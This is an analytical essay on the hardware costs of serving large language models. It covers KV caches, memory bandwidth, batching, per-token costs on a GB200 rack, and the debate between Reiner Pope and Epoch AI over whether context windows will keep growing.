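# Inference hardware, long context windows and the cost of frontier AI models

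## How a model reads and writes long text, and what limits the hardware

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and continues it. The company behind one pays for chips during training, the long computation that produces the model, and again during inference, when somebody uses it. The cost of each use depends heavily on how much text the model has to take into account. A programming assistant that has read a large code base costs far more per word it writes than a model answering a short question, and much of the extra money pays for moving data out of memory.

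Models handle text in tokens, pieces that average roughly three quarters of an English word. The context window is the largest number of tokens a model can take into account at once, including its own output. Kimi K2.6, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has a window of 256,000 tokens, a little under 200,000 words, according to Hugging Face's *Kimi K2.6* page. Two commercial models, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, have windows of up to a million tokens, according to *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), an estimate by the research group Epoch AI of how many tokens the world's chips could produce.

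### Weights, attention and the KV cache

A model consists mostly of weights, also called parameters, which are numbers fixed by training. The model multiplies its internal representation of each token by these weights in a stack of layers, 61 of them in Kimi K2.6. In the simplest designs, every token uses every weight. Kimi K2.6 has a mixture-of-experts design, where nearly every layer holds many separate blocks of weights ("experts") and a small router picks a few of them for each token. The router picks 8 of 384 experts, and one further expert handles every token. Memory has to hold all of the model's 1 trillion total parameters, but each token uses only 32 billion active parameters, and the amount of arithmetic grows only with the active ones.

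The weights work on each token separately. Attention is the step in which earlier tokens influence later ones. In every layer the model computes three lists of numbers from each token: a query, a key and a value. It compares the newest token's query with the key of every earlier token, which yields a score for each, and then adds up the earlier tokens' values in proportion to those scores. Several copies of this procedure, called heads, run side by side. Kimi K2.6 has 64 per layer. (Some newer designs use sparse attention, in which each new token consults only a selected part of the earlier ones.)

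A token's key and value depend only on that token and the ones before it. They do not change as the text grows, so the system can compute them once and store them in the KV cache. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), an account by engineers at the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek, explains that the model no longer has to recompute the keys and values of earlier tokens for every new token, but the chip has to fetch them from memory each time, and fetching becomes the bottleneck.

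The size of the cache depends on the model's design. At 16 bits per number, Zhao and colleagues give 516 KB per token for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and 70 KB for DeepSeek-V3, which compresses its keys and values with multi-head latent attention, one of several ways to shrink the cache. Kimi K2.6 uses the same method and the same number of layers. For each token, or about three quarters of a word, its cache holds 576 numbers in each of 61 layers. Stored at 8 bits per number, that takes about 35 KB, half of DeepSeek-V3's 70 KB. The same size follows from Epoch AI's figures.

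### Prefill and decode

A model serves a request in two stages. During prefill, it processes the whole input in parallel and builds the KV cache. During decode, it writes the answer one token at a time, reading the cache at each step and adding the new token's key and value to it.

The stages alternate in agentic workloads, where a model works with tools. The model might open a file, edit it, run a test, read the error message and try again, and the context grows with every step. If the system has kept the KV cache from the previous step, it gets a cache hit and only has to prefill the new material, such as the error message. If it has discarded the cache, it must process the entire history again.

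### Chips, memory and racks

An AI chip's computing speed, in FLOP/s, is the number of arithmetic operations it performs per second. Its memory bandwidth is the number of bytes per second it can read from its high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory beside the processor that holds the weights and the KV cache. SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA GB200 NVL72*, a specification page from a semiconductor research firm, lists 186 GB of usable HBM per chip, 8 TB/s of bandwidth and 10,000 trillion operations per second on 4-bit numbers, or half as many on 8-bit numbers. The chip can therefore perform 1,250 four-bit operations in the time it takes to read one byte from memory. If a task needs fewer operations per byte, the arithmetic units are idle part of the time because they are waiting for data.

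No single chip of this kind can hold a trillion-parameter model, whose weights fill 500 GB even at 4 bits each. Operators spread the model over a scale-up system, a group of chips joined by links fast enough for the group to work almost as one. In the GB200 NVL72 the group is a rack of 72 chips with 13.4 TB of HBM between them and a combined memory bandwidth of 576 TB/s. (NVIDIA also quotes 130 TB/s of "GPU bandwidth" for the rack. That number counts traffic over the links between the chips and has no place in the memory calculation.)

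The fast links matter most for mixture-of-experts models. Different experts sit on different chips, and any token may need any of them, so every chip has to exchange data with every other in each layer. Each chip can send 900 GB/s to its neighbours inside the rack, but only 50 GB/s outside it, through a 400-gigabit network card. Zhao and colleagues calculated that, if communication were the only limit, DeepSeek-V3 could generate at most 67 tokens per second for each user over the slower network and about 1,200 over the rack's links. They stress that nobody has tested the second figure, but the difference shows why a layer's experts should stay inside one rack.

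### The cost model

Epoch AI estimates the time for one pass through the model with a simple rule, and Patel and Pope derive nearly the same one in a 2026 blackboard lecture. (Dwarkesh Patel is a podcaster; Reiner Pope runs the chip start-up MatX and used to design AI chips at Google.) A pass needs a certain amount of arithmetic and a certain amount of reading from memory. The chips can do both at once, for example by loading the next layer's weights while they compute the current layer, so the slower of the two sets the time:

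> time for one pass = the larger of compute time and memory time
>
> compute time = batch size × operations per token ÷ FLOP/s
>
> memory time = (bytes of weights + batch size × context length × cache bytes per token) ÷ memory bandwidth

The batch size is the number of requests served together in one pass. The operations per token are two for each active parameter (one multiplication and one addition), plus those for attention, which grow with the number of earlier tokens. The compute line applies to decode, where each request adds one token to the pass. For prefill, it must be multiplied by the number of input tokens.

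That multiplication accounts for most of the difference between the stages. One of the cases Epoch AI calculates is Kimi K2.6 on a GB200 rack, with requests of 8,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens. In prefill, the rack reads the weights once, in 0.9 ms, and applies them to all 8,000 input tokens of every request. The arithmetic takes about 1 ms per request, so a batch of 100 requests needs about 100 ms of computing and less than 1 ms of memory traffic. Faster memory would not speed up this stage.

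Decode reverses the proportions, so reading memory takes longer than computing. The model generates the 1,000 output tokens one at a time, so the rack makes 1,000 passes and reads all the weights on each pass, which takes 868 ms in total. Over the whole answer, reading the caches adds 0.5 ms per request, and the arithmetic takes only about 0.3 ms per request. For the same batch of 100, reading memory takes about 918 ms and computing takes 30 ms.

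Running prefill and decode strictly in turn would leave either the arithmetic units or the memory underused at any moment. Many operators use chunked prefill, which processes pieces of the next batch's input on the arithmetic units that decode leaves idle. Others give each stage its own group of chips, as DeepSeek does in production.

### What batching can and cannot spread

All requests use the same weights, so once the chips have fetched a weight from memory, they can apply it to every request in the batch. The fetch time per request is therefore the total fetch time divided by the batch size. Reading Kimi K2.6's weights once takes 868 microseconds on the GB200 rack. That works out to 8.7 microseconds per token produced with a batch of 100 requests, 0.87 with 1,000, and less than 0.1 with 10,000. At batch sizes below about 100, the rack can skip experts that no request uses, so the time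 per token for very small batches is somewhat lower than this division implies. Patel and Pope estimate that serving users one at a time could cost a thousand times more than batching them.

Each KV cache, by contrast, records one particular conversation, so other requests can't use it, and a batch twice as large has twice as many caches to read. For a context of 128,000 tokens, reading the cache takes 7.8 microseconds per output token whether the batch holds ten requests or a thousand. This is also why Patel and Pope doubt that a provider could sell a very cheap "slow mode". Customers willing to wait would allow larger batches, but the time spent reading the weights is already divided among so many requests that larger batches would save little.

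As a rule of thumb, reading the weights stops being the bottleneck when the number of requests in a batch reaches about 300 times the ratio of total to active parameters. The 300 is the number of multiplications a chip can perform in the time it takes to read one weight, and it has stayed fairly steady over several generations of hardware. For Kimi K2.6, the ratio is about 31, so the rule gives about 9,400 requests, close to the 9,800 calculated from the rack's specifications.

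However, the rule ignores the cache, which is a large omission for this model. At the hardware's peak rates, once a context passes roughly 2,300 tokens, reading a request's cache takes longer than all the arithmetic for its next token. Beyond that length, memory bandwidth limits decode at every batch size. The compression method narrows the gap between memory time and arithmetic time because it reduces the data to be read, and because working directly on the compressed cache takes three to four times as many attention operations as ordinary attention. Even so, at long contexts the memory reads take almost three times as long as the arithmetic.

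### Kimi K2.6 on one rack

The rack has 13.4 TB of HBM. The weights take 500 GB, which leaves 12.9 TB for KV caches, ignoring the working space that real software needs. Dividing the 12.9 TB by the size of one cache gives the number of sessions that fit.

When the rack's memory is full, each pass reads all 13.4 TB at 576 TB/s, which takes 23 ms at any context length. Each pass produces one token for every session, so the read time per output token is 23 ms divided by the number of sessions, which depends on context length.

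SemiAnalysis puts the retail rental price of this system at $4.00 per chip per hour, or $288 an hour for the rack, which is 8 cents a second.

| Context (tokens) | Cache per session | Sessions that fit | Read time per output token | Cost per million output tokens, full bandwidth | The same at 30% of bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 0.28 GB | 45,900 | 0.51 microseconds | $0.04 | $0.14 |
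| 128,000 | 4.5 GB | 2,870 | 8.1 microseconds | $0.65 | $2.16 |
| 1,000,000 | 35 GB | 367 | 63 microseconds | $5.07 | $16.90 |

The last row is hypothetical, since Kimi K2.6 stops at 256,000 tokens. Of its 63 microseconds, 61 are spent reading the session's own cache and about 2 reading its share of the weights. At that length, the time spent on memory traffic depends almost entirely on the size of the cache per token rather than the size of the model. At Llama 3.1 405B's 516 KB per token, the cache for a single million-token session would take up 516 GB, more than all of Kimi K2.6's weights.

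The four cents in the first row covers only memory traffic. Nobody would run 45,900 sessions on one rack, because their prefill would overload the arithmetic units long before the memory filled. With chunked prefill and requests of 8,000 tokens in and 1,000 out, Epoch AI finds that computing becomes the limit at about 870 simultaneous requests. (Its combined formula uses 0.5 ms of decode arithmetic per request, but its own derivation gives 0.3 ms, which would raise the limit to nearly 1,100.) At 25,000 tokens of input, the limit drops to 130.

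All the dollar figures scale with the rent, which varies widely. SemiAnalysis estimates $1.86 per chip-hour for a very large cloud company that owns its racks. CoreWeave's *Cloud Pricing*, the public price list of a company that rents out AI chips, shows $13.77 for the same chip on demand. Across that range, the $16.90 in the bottom row could be anywhere from about $8 to $58.

### From peak figures to measured ones

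Real systems do not reach the speeds on the specification sheet. To estimate the gap, Epoch AI compared its formulas with 111 benchmark runs of Kimi K2.5, which has the same architecture as K2.6, on various Nvidia systems. The runs come from InferenceX, a public collection of inference tests that SemiAnalysis maintains. Epoch AI then chose three correction factors so that its predictions matched the measured waiting time for the first token and the time for each later token as closely as possible. In the best fit, the chips ran at 65% of their peak computing speed and 30% of their peak bandwidth, with a fixed delay of 5 ms per pass.

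The 30% is lower than Epoch AI expected, and the memory itself probably runs at a higher share of its rated speed. The formulas leave out communication between chips, so the fit counts that time as lost bandwidth. One set of factors also has to cover different machines and software, and the largest of the Kimi tests used much smaller systems than a full 72-chip rack. Without the correction, the formulas overestimated throughput fivefold on average, though by less in the high-throughput runs. For the 8,000-token case, the correction lowers a rack's output from around 640,000 tokens per second to 400,000. This is a smaller cut than 30% would suggest, because computing limits that case more than memory does. The full correction applies to a long decode, as the last column of the table shows. It seems best to treat 30% as a rough allowance that could be far off for a well-tuned rack.

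Low effective bandwidth also slows output for each user. At 30%, a full rack needs 78 ms to read its memory, and with the 5 ms delay each session gets 12 tokens a second. Epoch AI assumes that users will accept no less than 35 tokens a second. If an operator reached that speed just by admitting fewer sessions, a rack would hold only about 100 sessions of a million tokens each, and the cost would rise from $16.90 to about $22 per million output tokens.

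In speculative decoding, a small draft model guesses the next several tokens, and the main model checks all the guesses in a single pass and keeps those that match its own predictions. Each accepted guess saves one read of the weights and the cache. Epoch AI estimates a speedup of about threefold for decode with the best implementations, or 1.6 to 2 times for a whole request, since prefill gets no faster.

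A threefold speedup would bring the full rack to about 36 tokens per second for each user, just over the threshold, and would cut the cost from $16.90 to between $5 and $6. The saving depends on spare computing power, because checking several guesses takes more arithmetic than producing one token.

### Where attention's quadratic cost begins to matter

The arithmetic has mattered little at long context so far, but it matters more in prefill. Each input token has to attend to all the tokens before it, so doubling the prompt's length doubles both the number of tokens and the average number each one attends to. Attention's total work therefore grows with the square of the length, while the work on the weights grows linearly.

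Epoch AI's formula allows an estimate of how much computation attention takes in Kimi K2.6. With keys and values of 128 numbers each, 64 heads and 61 layers, attending to one earlier token takes about 2 million operations. Passing a token through the active weights takes 64 billion, as many as attending to 32,000 earlier tokens. The chips run attention on 8-bit numbers at half the speed of the weight computation, so the two take equal time at about 16,000 earlier tokens. The average token in a prompt has half the prompt before it, so attention accounts for about half of the prefill time for a 32,000-token prompt, 80% at 128,000 tokens and 97% at a million.

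Patel and Pope place the threshold much higher, "up in the millions of tokens", and leave the quadratic term out of their equations. Their figure is higher partly because they assume a model with perhaps 100 billion active parameters, which does more work on weights for every token. But a model of that size with Kimi K2.6's attention would still do as many operations on attention as on weights for a token with 100,000 others before it. Their figure can only hold for designs that do far less attention work per token. For a model like Kimi K2.6, the quadratic term matters from tens of thousands of tokens. The disagreement has no practical effect on decode, where reading from memory takes longer than attention's arithmetic.

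The cost of reading a long text depends on how often the system has to read it. At 65% of peak computing speed, one prefill of a million tokens would occupy the whole rack for 4.4 seconds and cost about 35 cents. At 30% of peak bandwidth and without speculative decoding, the rack would take the same 4.4 seconds to generate 21,000 tokens of output at that context length. With 128,000 tokens of context, generating about 3,200 tokens would take as long as the prefill. Most of the cost of producing a one-page summary of a long report is therefore for arithmetic. Memory accounts for most of the cost when an agent keeps its cache from step to step and writes tens of thousands of tokens against the same long history. If the system loses the cache between steps, it has to repeat the prefill each time, which adds the cost of the arithmetic again.

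## The case that memory will keep very long contexts expensive

In Patel and Pope's lecture, Reiner Pope uses this cost model to argue that context windows have already reached roughly the length at which memory traffic starts to dominate their cost, and that better hardware will not move that point far. "The HBM is where it is," he says of high-bandwidth memory, and he sees no good way around that limit.

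Pope has a commercial interest in the question because he runs the chip company MatX. Patel tells his audience that he has invested in it. MatX advertises its first chip as combining HBM, for long contexts, with SRAM, the small and very fast memory on the processor itself. The company has raised $500 million, and *Exclusive-Anthropic planned, then abandoned $7 billion purchase of MatX, sources say* (Cherney and Hu, 2026) reported that Anthropic considered buying it. Pope gains if customers believe that memory determines the cost of long context. But his chip depends on the same kind of HBM as its competitors, so his pessimism about HBM applies to his own product too.

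### Why cost rises with length

In a large batch with short contexts, the arithmetic for each output token takes longer than reading the cache, so the reads add no cost. The reads take longer as the context grows, and at some length the two times are equal. Beyond this crossover, the cost of an output token rises in proportion to the context. If the crossover is at 100,000 tokens, a 200,000-token context doubles the cost and leaves the arithmetic units idle half the time.

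Pope's equations suggest that operators can't lower the cost of reading caches much by spending more on hardware. Larger batches don't reduce this cost per request, because each request has its own cache. A larger scale-up system reads a cache faster by splitting the work across more chips, but the operator has to rent all of them, so the cost stays about the same.

Pipelining, which puts a model's early layers on one rack and its later layers on others, doesn't help either. With four racks, each stores a quarter of the weights and a quarter of every session's cache. But a batch is on only one rack at a time, so the operator needs four batches in progress to keep all the racks busy. Four batches bring four times as many caches, so each chip stores as much cache as before.

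The remaining option is better chips. Pope puts the growth in memory bandwidth per chip at 1.5 to 2 times per generation. Computing speed has grown at a similar rate across three generations of NVIDIA chips, so the crossover for a given model has stayed about the same. New chips make all tokens cheaper, but they don't make long contexts cheaper relative to short ones.

Pope finds support in the history of context windows. He says they grew from about 8,000 tokens to between 100,000 and 200,000 around the time of GPT-4, then stayed there for a year or two. He takes this as a sign that those lengths balance cost and usefulness. This is weaker evidence than the equations. Million-token windows were already on sale when he spoke, and growth could also have slowed because models made poor use of very long inputs. His claim is easier to defend if it is about the length customers can afford to use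 routinely, rather than the maximum on offer.

### Estimating a cache from Gemini's prices

Google charges more for its Gemini 3.1 Pro model when a prompt exceeds 200,000 tokens. Patel gives the increase as 50%. Pope reasons that competition keeps prices close to cost, because a rival could undercut anybody who charged much more, and that a provider with two price levels wants to make a profit at every length. The step in the price should then be near the crossover. If so, anyone can work out the size of the cache by setting memory time equal to compute time at 200,000 tokens. The batch size cancels out, and, if the batch is large enough to ignore the weight reads, this remains:

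> cache bytes per token = active parameters ÷ (multiplications the chip can do per byte read × context length at the crossover)

Pope assumes 100 billion active parameters and uses his ratio of 300 for the multiplications, which gives 100 billion / (300 × 200,000) = 1,667 bytes per token. He considers this plausible, if a little small. In some designs, such as the one Character.AI has described, all the layers that look far back share a single stored record. If that record held eight keys and eight values of 128 numbers each, the model would store 2 × 8 × 128 = 2,048 numbers per token.

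The chip can do 300 multiplications in the time it takes to read one 4-bit weight, which is half a byte, so the ratio must be doubled to 600 per byte. SemiAnalysis' figures for the GB200 imply that the rack can do 360 quadrillion 4-bit multiplications per second, each paired with an addition. At that speed, 100 billion multiplications take 0.28 microseconds. The rack can read 160 MB in that time, or 800 bytes for each of the 200,000 tokens.

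Pope's 1,667 is therefore a count of 4-bit values, equal to about 830 bytes. It would be correct as a number of bytes for a model that computes with 8-bit numbers, because the chip runs those at half the speed. Epoch AI's correction factors, fitted to real systems, would reduce the 800 bytes to about 370, because memory falls further short of its rated speed than arithmetic does.

Kimi K2.6 stores about 35 KB per token, 21 times Pope's figure and 44 times the corrected one. With the same equation, its crossover comes at about 1,500 tokens instead of 200,000. Including attention's arithmetic raises that to about 2,300.

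Gemini might have a far smaller cache, or it might read only a small part of its cache at each step. The equation gives the bytes the chips read for each token of context, and they can read fewer bytes than they store. A model with Kimi K2.6's cache would fit the corrected figure if sparse attention let it read 1/44 of the cache at each step.

More active parameters would also move the crossover to longer contexts, because they add arithmetic without adding to the cache. But a model with 35 KB of cache per token would need 4.4 trillion active parameters to move it to 200,000 tokens, or a little under 3 trillion if attention's arithmetic counts too. Even the lower number is almost three times Kimi K2.6's total parameters, so model size could explain part of the gap but is unlikely to explain all of it.

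The premium may also have little to do with cost. On Google's price list, only the output price rises by 50%, from $12 to $18 per million tokens, while the input price doubles from $2 to $4. Pope's model predicts almost no change for input, because he treats attention's arithmetic as negligible at these lengths. But that arithmetic is substantial in a model like Kimi K2.6 and could justify a higher price for new input. Google Cloud's *Cost of building and deploying AI models in Agent Platform* lists the same doubling for cached input, from 20 to 40 cents. The system has already processed cached input, so the arithmetic would not explain that increase, and the shared multiplier looks more like a pricing rule than a measured cost.

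The size of the price increase is a further problem. If cost rises in proportion to length beyond 200,000 tokens, a 50% increase covers it only up to 300,000. At a million tokens, each output token would cost Google five times as much as at 200,000. Google could still make a profit there at one and a half times its normal price, but only if that normal price were more than three times the cost at 200,000 tokens. That would contradict the assumption that prices stay close to cost, which the whole estimate depends on. Epoch AI guesses that OpenAI's GPT models earn a gross margin of 50%, which would also put prices well above cost.

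Other companies' prices don't rise at a common threshold. The programmer Simon Willison noted in March 2026 that OpenAI's premium for GPT-5.4 began at 272,000 tokens, while Anthropic charged no premium on two of its models for contexts of up to a million tokens. Anthropic's costs presumably also rise with length, so it must be spreading the extra cost over all its customers or accepting a lower margin on long requests. The price step at 200,000 tokens therefore seems a poor basis for estimating Gemini's cache.

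### What output prices imply

Patel also concludes from token prices that providers are very short of memory bandwidth, and Pope agrees. Output tokens cost several times more than input tokens (three to five times, as Pope recalls). Arithmetic sets the cost of processing input (prefill), and generating output (decode) needs about the same amount of arithmetic per token. If output costs five times as much, memory reads during decode must take about five times as long as the arithmetic.

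Google's prices are hard to reconcile with a crossover at 200,000 tokens. In a large batch, arithmetic should be the limit for any context shorter than the crossover, so output should cost about as much as input. But Google charges six times as much for output as for input on prompts below 200,000 tokens. For longer prompts the ratio falls to 4.5, although Pope's model predicts that it will rise.

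The cache size can also be estimated from the output price. Epoch AI puts the average request in agentic coding at about 25,000 input tokens. If memory takes six times as long as arithmetic at that length, a model with 100 billion active parameters would have a cache of about 38 KB per token, or 18 KB with Epoch AI's correction factors. Both figures are much closer to Kimi K2.6's 35 KB than to 1,667 bytes.

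These estimates are still rough. Google doesn't publish the typical length of its requests, and shorter ones would imply a larger cache. If batches are small, reading the weights takes up part of the memory time, which would imply a smaller cache. Speculative decoding would imply a larger one. Margins on input and output may also differ. Still, the ratio is what one would expect from a model whose crossover comes at a few thousand tokens.

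### A month of work in one context

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has argued that models may not need to keep learning by changing their weights, because what they learn from the text in their context could be enough for human-level AI. Patel asks Pope what the memory limit means for this prediction. In that case, Patel says, a model would need a context of 100 million tokens to match an employee who has worked with you for a month. Pope answers that memory bandwidth would make contexts so much longer than today's prohibitively expensive.

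Patel doesn't derive the figure of 100 million tokens. A person who read 250 words a minute for 176 working hours would take in about 3.5 million. The 100 million figure makes sense if the context also has to hold images and sound, or if an agent produces and reads far more text than a person would.

The cost of such a session would depend on the size of the cache. The table compares three cache sizes on a GB200 rack running a model with Kimi K2.6's weights, using the earlier rent of $4.00 per chip-hour.

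| Cache read per token of context | Cache for 100 million tokens | Sessions that fit on a rack | Cost per million output tokens, full bandwidth | The same at 30% of bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 bytes (Pope's sum, corrected) | 80 GB | 161 | $12 | $39 |
| 1,667 bytes (Pope's figure) | 167 GB | 77 | $24 | $80 |
| 35 KB (Kimi K2.6) | 3.5 TB | 3 | $510 | $1,700 |

With Kimi K2.6's cache, Pope's forecast is clearly right. A rack worth millions of dollars would serve three users, and a million tokens of output would cost around a hundred times what Google charges. With the cache he infers from Gemini's prices, the cost is only one to five times Google's price for long prompts, and a company might well pay that for something that replaces an employee's month of experience. So his estimate of the cache undermines his forecast. But the price of output suggests that the estimate is wrong,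 which would make the forecast more convincing.

Pope also leaves out the cost of processing the input. With Kimi K2.6's attention, processing 100 million tokens once would occupy the rack for about 12 hours at 65% of its peak speed and cost around $3,400. If the system lost the cache, it would have to process them again.

If each chip generation has 1.5 to 2 times the memory bandwidth of the last, and rent per chip doesn't rise, it would take 7 to 12 generations for a 100-million-token context to become as cheap to read as a million-token context is now.

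### Pope's concession on sparse attention

All of these costs depend on each new token reading the entire cache, which Pope concedes isn't necessary. He tells Patel that sparse attention "gives you a get-out for sure". In some of DeepSeek's published designs, he says, the memory read grows only with the square root of the context length, so a context a hundred times longer would take ten times as much reading. MatX itself has done research that combines a form of sparse attention with speculative decoding (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

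He gives three reasons why sparse attention may not be enough. A model that consults too few earlier tokens gives worse answers, which limits how sparse attention can be. Providers may already be using the method, so today's prices and context windows would already reflect the saving. And context windows have not grown much, which he takes as evidence that nobody has found a solution.

The loss of quality is the most serious of these, but Pope doesn't measure where it begins. The suggestion that providers already use sparse attention is a guess, and he admits that it's hard to know what the laboratories do. If they don't use it, most of the saving is still to come. The lack of growth in context windows could have other causes, and it doesn't rule out a technique that laboratories are only starting to adopt.

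Pope names memory capacity, along with bandwidth, as a main limit on very long contexts. Sparse attention reduces how much data the chips read, but not necessarily how much they store. If a model has to be able to consult any part of a month's history, the system has to keep all of it somewhere. At Kimi K2.6's 35 KB per token, that takes 3.5 TB for each session, however little of it the system reads for each new token.

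## The case that context windows will keep growing and will matter

In *The huge potential implications of long context inference*, an essay from around autumn 2025 that considers windows of up to 10 billion tokens, Epoch AI argues that very long contexts would let a model keep learning after its release and would make longer training runs possible. Epoch AI says that windows had been growing 30-fold a year, so both could happen soon.

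### Learning from a record of past work

A deployed model's weights normally stay fixed, so whatever the model works out during a session is lost at the end unless something puts it back into the context next time. Such a model lacks continual learning. Some researchers use that term only for changes to the weights, but Epoch AI also counts anything a model picks up from its context and can still act on later.

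Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, sometimes correct their own mistakes. If a correction stays in the context, the model can use it when the same problem comes up again. With a long enough context, it could use months of such corrections.

How much experience fits in a context window depends on how it is recorded. Epoch AI's high estimate is for a screen recording with two images a second at 250 tokens each, or 500 tokens per second. Its low estimate is for text. A person might read 30,000 tokens a day and produce another 60,000 by thinking at the speed of speech for six hours. Epoch AI rounds the total up to 100,000 a day, or about 35 million a year.

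| Context (tokens) | Screen recording | Text alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 33 minutes | 10 days |
| 10 million | 5.6 hours | 100 days |
| 100 million | 56 hours | 2.7 years |
| 10 billion | 5,560 hours | 274 years |

Epoch AI describes the 5,560 hours as eight months, which is right for a continuous recording. In eight-hour working days, it is closer to three years. A working month takes about 2 million tokens as text and more than 300 million as a screen recording, so Patel's figure of 100 million falls between the two.

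Two thirds of the text estimate is inner speech, which nobody can record from a human employee. An AI agent's reasoning is already text, so the estimate suits agents better, but they also produce text much faster. At 35 tokens per second, an agent writing continuously would fill a million-token window in eight hours and produce the human's 35 million tokens in less than 12 days.

On the GB200 rack, with a cache the size of Kimi K2.6's, those 35 million tokens would take up 1.2 TB. Output would cost about $180 per million tokens at full bandwidth, or $590 at 30% of it. Those costs are far above today's prices, but a few generations of better chips could close the gap. A 10-billion-token cache would fill more than 26 racks for a single session. Epoch AI accepts that contexts of this length need a lot of progress in hardware and algorithms.

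### What a record leaves out

Much of what people learn at work is hard to put into words, and a summary of past sessions may lose it. Epoch AI concedes part of this objection but offers several replies. With a much larger window, a model needs to summarise less. It could also use idle time to review its recent work and connect it with what it already knew, and training could improve the notes it makes. The context can also include images and sound, converted into tokens. Alternatively, developers could train a KV cache directly, so that it holds knowledge more densely than any written summary.

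Of these replies, keeping more of the original record or adding images makes the memory problem worse, while a trained cache could reduce it. Epoch AI offers them as possibilities and doesn't report tests of any of them. It also points out that companies would have to digitise their work and share it with the model, however large the window.

The main alternative to longer context windows is to change the model's weights. Ordinary retraining on new material tends to damage what a model already knows. According to *The week of Oct 20* (2025), a digest of AI papers, researchers at Meta reduced that damage by 89% when they updated only the memory slots that the new knowledge activates most. *Learning Long Context at Inference* describes a method from Arnuv Tandon, Karan Dalal and colleagues in which a model retrains some of its weights as it reads. The model's accuracy and speed held steady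 up to 128,000 tokens. If the method worked for months of experience, a model could learn on the job without an enormous cache, but 128,000 tokens is about an eighth of the length of the context windows now on sale.

### Longer training runs

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, something scores the attempt, and training makes the behaviour behind high scores more likely. Longer tasks produce longer attempts, which have to fit in the context window. Success may also be rare, and if one attempt in a hundred succeeds, a laboratory needs about a hundred attempts to get one example worth learning from. Epoch AI mentions choosing an AI research direction as a task where months can pass before anybody knows whether the choice was good.

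Scoring also takes long contexts, because a model that checks a long piece of work has to read and reason about it. Epoch AI cites the "Universal Verifier" that OpenAI used to improve GPT-5. Long contexts are also useful for building the simulated settings in which models practise. For Kimi K2, an earlier model in the Kimi series, the developers had language models generate many of the tools, agents, tasks and transcripts. Epoch AI expects better settings to need longer reasoning and more interaction between agents.

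Output limits have since risen, as this argument predicts. Google's documentation for Gemini 3 Pro, from November 2025, gives a maximum output of 65,536 tokens. Yang (2026), in *谷歌 Gemini 4 Argon 上线* for the Chinese news site DoNews, reported that Gemini 4 Argon can write up to 1,048,576 tokens, a 16-fold increase in eleven months. But the input, the model's reasoning and its answer all share one window of about a million tokens, so Google has let the model write more without enlarging the window.

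Long attempts also slow research. At 35 tokens per second, an attempt of 10 million tokens takes more than three days. Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher quoted by Epoch AI, says that laboratories can run some experiments in parallel but often need the results of one before they can plan the next. He calls this "the strongest case for long timelines", meaning a slow arrival of very capable AI. Epoch AI agrees that the problem is fundamental and answers only that the obstacles don't look insurmountable. Faster decoding would help with attempts that consist mostly of writing, but it would do little for a task that has to wait weeks for a real experiment.

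### Did windows really grow 30-fold a year?

Epoch AI estimates that the longest context windows grew 30-fold a year, with a 90% confidence interval of 10 to 50. The estimate comes from its data on 123 models released between May 2023 and June 2025. Epoch AI selected models whose windows were among the ten longest when released, then fitted a straight line to the logarithm of window length over time.

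This method probably overstates the trend, because the line starts with ordinary models and ends with ones that have extremely long windows. The first ten models in the data qualify automatically, including Llama 2 and a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo, which both have 4,000-token windows. By 2025, a model with a 200,000-token window no longer qualified.

Measuring only the record context window avoids this problem, but the result depends heavily on the starting point. The record grew 44-fold a year from PaLM 2-M's 8,000 tokens in May 2023 to Llama 4 Scout's 10 million in April 2025. If we start eight weeks later, with Claude 2's 100,000 tokens, the growth rate is 14-fold a year. Without Llama 4 Scout, the record didn't rise in the last year of the data.

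Google had a 10-million-token window working in 2024. According to Google's *What is a long context window?*, the Gemini 1.5 team planned for 128,000 tokens until the researcher Nikolay Savinov suggested a million, and the team went on to test 10 million. Google held back the 10-million-token version because it cost too much to run, according to Epoch AI's essay. The million-token version became available without a waiting list on 10 April 2024 (Willison, 2024, *Gemini 1.5 Pro public preview*).

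A year later, Google advertised 2 million tokens as "coming soon" for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but kept the general release at 1 million. FutureSearch's *What maximum INPUT context window will Gemini 3.5 Pro officially advertise* (2026) cites this as a reason to doubt rumours of a larger window for a later model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page lists a context window of 1.05 million tokens, of which at most 922,000 can be input.

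The table shows the main steps in the largest windows on offer, along with the version that Google withheld.

| Date | Model | Window (tokens) | Remarks | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | GPT-4 | 32,000 | | Epoch AI |
| July 2023 | Claude 2 | 100,000 | | Epoch AI |
| November 2023 | Claude 2.1 | 200,000 | | Epoch AI |
| February 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Pro, research version | 10 million | Withheld because of cost | Epoch AI |
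| April 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1 million | Public preview | Willison |
| May 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 2 million | | Epoch AI |
| April 2025 | Llama 4 Scout | 10 million | Open model from Meta | Epoch AI |
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 1.05 million | | Google |
| October 2026 | Gemini 4 Argon | 1.05 million | Shared by input and output | Yang |
| Late 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 1.05 million | Input limited to 922,000 | OpenAI |

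Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all offer context windows of about 1 million tokens. If windows had grown 30-fold a year from 2 million tokens in May 2024, they would now hold about 10 billion, the length imagined in Epoch AI's essay. Even 10-fold annual growth would have brought them to nearly 700 million.

Pope is therefore right that windows have stopped growing, although they stopped at a million tokens, not the 100,000 to 200,000 he remembers. Since 2024, long windows have mainly become more widely available. Anthropic raised Claude Sonnet 4 from 200,000 tokens to a million in 2025, but it had been able to do so for some time. In the March 2024 announcement that Willison quotes, Anthropic said that all three Claude 3 models could accept more than a million tokens. This and Google's withheld version suggest that longer windows are technically possible and that companies limit them because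 of cost or quality.

Pope's explanation, that memory bandwidth sets a balance point, is harder to confirm. The clearest evidence for such a limit is Google's decision about the 10-million-token version, though "cost" there may include arithmetic as well as memory. But if hardware fixed the balance point, competing products should have settled on similar context lengths, and they haven't. In 2026, Epoch AI noted that Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, supports a million tokens by default with the newest models. OpenAI's Codex compacts the context, replacing older material with a shorter version, before it reaches 272,000 tokens. Senior OpenAI staff advise users not to raise that limit, even though the models accept nearly four times as much.

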